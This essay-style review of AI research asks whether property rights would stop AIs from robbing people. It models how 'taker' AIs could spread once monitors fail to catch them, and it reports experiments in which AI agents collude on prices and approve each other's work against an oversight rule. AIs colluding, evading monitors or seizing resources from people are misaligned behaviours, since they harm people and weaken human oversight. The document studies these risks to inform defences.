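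The argument is weakest if AIs can clearly separate people from AIs. Grace reasons that each AI could then guess that the others would take the AIs' side, so they wouldn't need a risky plot. They could also treat the robbery as a special case, since there would be no other obvious group to rob next. In the calculation above, p would be close to zero. Grace therefore recommends one law for everyone, a wide variety of robots, and mixtures of human and robot that blur the distinction.

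Assadi replies that most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and expects future conflicts to be between coalitions that each include both people and AIs. Assadi thinks denying AIs rights would do the most to turn them against people as a group. But equal rights would not remove every difference between people and AIs. Filan suggested on AXRP that AIs might be much easier to upgrade than people. AIs that expected upgrades to keep them useful would have less reason to fear a rule against those who are no longer useful. Assadi asked why people couldn't have upgrades too, and thought people would have enough at stake to pay for them even if they cost much more.

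AIs might also become so good at cooperating that they could rob people without disagreeing about what to do afterward. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when they hide information or can't commit to keeping their promises. The AIs might jointly design another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly build a weakness into the enforcer.

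Assadi also points out that Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his stock. The seller understands ownership well enough for the law to protect him, even if he never understands how Amazon works. Filan accepted on AXRP that this shows large differences in organization rarely shut anyone out, but not that they never will. The example also leaves out the government, which is stronger than Amazon and would punish it for stealing. In the future Assadi describes, AIs own most of the property and might well also control the government.

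### Why don't people trade with ants?

People who expect AIs to ignore human property often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they have the reason wrong, and that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or chase other insects off crops. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about 5 dollars' worth of food a day, while human cleaners charge around 35 dollars an hour. Even an agreement that ants would leave the house and we wouldn't kill them would benefit both sides. An AI could tell us what it wants and what it would pay, and it wouldn't need to explain its most difficult ideas to do so.

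This answers the claim that a great difference in intelligence makes trade impossible, but it does not show that trade would continue. Ants can do things that we can't, whereas Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. Communication doesn't always lead to trade either. People communicate well enough with dogs and horses to get useful work from them, but mostly own and breed them instead of bargaining with them.

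On AXRP, Filan made the related objection that people kill pigs, which plainly don't want to die, without worrying that a stronger species might follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how later AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know that stronger ones are coming. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on the dangers of AI still eat meat, although they have thought about stronger AIs for years. This is some evidence that the fear of being treated the same way is weak when the victims seem different enough.

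### One giant or many small thefts

If one AI became stronger than all the others combined, nobody could punish it. Assadi accepts this but puts the chance that AIs will improve their own software explosively at only 5 to 10 per cent. Such an explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. Assadi thinks AI may well have met this condition recently, but expects shortages of chips and new data to slow progress.

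An AI could also outgrow the others without an explosion. If it began with 1 per cent of all resources and doubled them every six months, while the others doubled theirs every year, it would own more than half within seven years. A strike by the others would restrain it only if it still needed their work. On AXRP, Assadi put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The possibility of a single dominant AI accounts for much of the remaining risk.

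Small thefts could destroy the system more gradually. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking something from people. With 200 such AIs acting independently, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so, and each unpunished theft would give the rest less reason to refrain from stealing. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police one another, just as the United States should have kept settlers off Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the United States would have struggled to police its own president.

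Assadi also hopes that property rights would give companies a reason to build better AIs. A company whose AIs kept their wages would recover its costs only if it trained them to want to pay it back. Filan noted that a company that could do this could presumably also train them to leave people alone, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi answered that the AIs' values would drift as later generations replaced the first, so people would eventually need protection from AIs whose values nobody chose.

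### Why takers might spread

Mohseni's model of selection describes how such drift could turn against people. Some AIs are "sharers" that leave people a share of resources, and others are "takers" that keep everything. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, takers grow faster unless somebody catches and punishes them. They lose ground only if

penalty × chance of catching them > share left to people.

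The penalty is the fraction of its resources that an AI loses when it is caught robbing people. It could come from other AIs, developers who shut the AI down, or customers who leave, so a joint boycott would count.

Suppose sharers leave people 10 per cent, a taker that is caught loses half its resources, and monitors catch 80 per cent of takers while takers are rare. If the monitors are AIs from the same population and takers don't report one another, the chance of catching a taker falls as takers become more common.

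| Takers' share of AI resources | Chance of catching one | What a taker keeps on average | What a sharer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 75% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 8% | 96% | 90% |

Takers die out if their share is below 75 per cent and take over if it is above. If monitors catch only 30 per cent of takers at the start, this tipping point falls to 33 per cent, and if they catch fewer than 20 per cent, a single taker is enough to begin a takeover. People would be much safer if they needed only 1 per cent of resources, because the tipping point would then be 97.5 per cent with the better monitors and 93 per cent with those that catch 30 per cent at the start.

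Takers don't necessarily spread quickly. Suppose an AI that keeps all the gains doubles its resources every year, while one that leaves people 10 per cent of the gains grows by 90 per cent. Without punishment, takers that start with 1 per cent of AI resources would need about 90 years to reach half. If both kinds of AI grew that much every month instead, takers would need only about seven and a half years.

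Caring about people doesn't solve the problem by itself. When one AI gives something to people, every other AI that cares about them is pleased too, so each would rather another did the giving. In Mohseni's model, the most caring AIs do the giving and therefore grow more slowly. If even one AI cares too little, people's share eventually falls to or below the minimum they need to match their old standard of living.

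Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AIs they watch, so that the chance of catching takers doesn't fall as takers spread. But human monitors may find it harder to catch takers as AIs become more capable. The model also assumes that sharers punish takers. Assadi gives them a motive, but that doesn't show that AIs would act on it.

### Do AI agents punish one another now?

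AI agents can cooperate for a long time without being ready to punish anyone who stops. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) studied whether AI sellers kept prices high by threatening to punish any seller that undercut them. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next moves with and without the cut. Of nine models that had only received instructions, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Models told to punish did so, which suggests that the others were able to punish but not inclined to.

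Tran and Yu also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against copies of itself, none of which systematically cheated, it learned to ignore its rival's actions. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but not to punish cuts. Against a rival that cheated, it learned to match the rival's price cuts. When copies of this last version competed, matching made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. The model learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival only when the researchers forced such wars into its training. If larger models learn this way, AIs that have always respected human property may not have learned how to respond to the first robbery.

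If an AI robbed people, the AIs that would have to punish it would not be the victims. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) tested this kind of punishment by showing five models 60 proposals for splitting 30 dollars between two other players. Several models gave up money to punish unfair splits, much as people do. In a similar game, *Outraged AI* (2025) found that models gave more weight to the emotions they reported than to the cost of punishing. But *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models punished less when they reasoned before answering, in a game where a bystander could give up 6 points to take 30 from a selfish player. This is discouraging, since AIs that own property would presumably think carefully about costs.

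Being able to punish one another also did little to make AI agents cooperate in groups. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players contribute tokens to a common pot and can pay to fine one another. Allowing fines raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but AI agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The CoopEval models did often refuse to cooperate with partners that had refused before, but they gave up much less by doing so than they would by fighting a robber.

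AIs might also collude against people instead of policing one another. Collusion seems to be harder in larger and more varied groups, which supports Assadi's hope for many kinds of AI. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), groups of three patient AI sellers raised prices 36 per cent above the competitive level, groups of four 11 per cent and groups of five 3 per cent. Collusion also broke down when AI agents built on language models faced sellers that used a simpler learning algorithm. But *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, although they often made less profit as a result.

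In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran the experiment closest to Mohseni's monitors. Two agents checked each other's code and were allowed to approve it only after reading a complete log of the other's work. The logs were always too long to send, so the agents should have rejected everything, but they usually earned more by approving. Once a pair had started approving each other's work, Cahyono changed the conditions.

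| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

Bringing in an outsider didn't reliably stop agents from breaking the rule together. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one of a different model and kept giving rewards, the new pair was breaking the rule together again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Without rewards, the newcomer never broke the rule, though its partner often did.

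The rule was impossible to satisfy and most of the work was probably sound, so these agents were not hiding bad work from people. When Cahyono let them send complete logs and planted faulty code, agents that had been breaking the rule approved the faulty code in only 2 of 135 cases. An AI monitor that can't check whether another AI has robbed someone may accept that AI's account, and giving the monitor the evidence may do more good than replacing or fining it.
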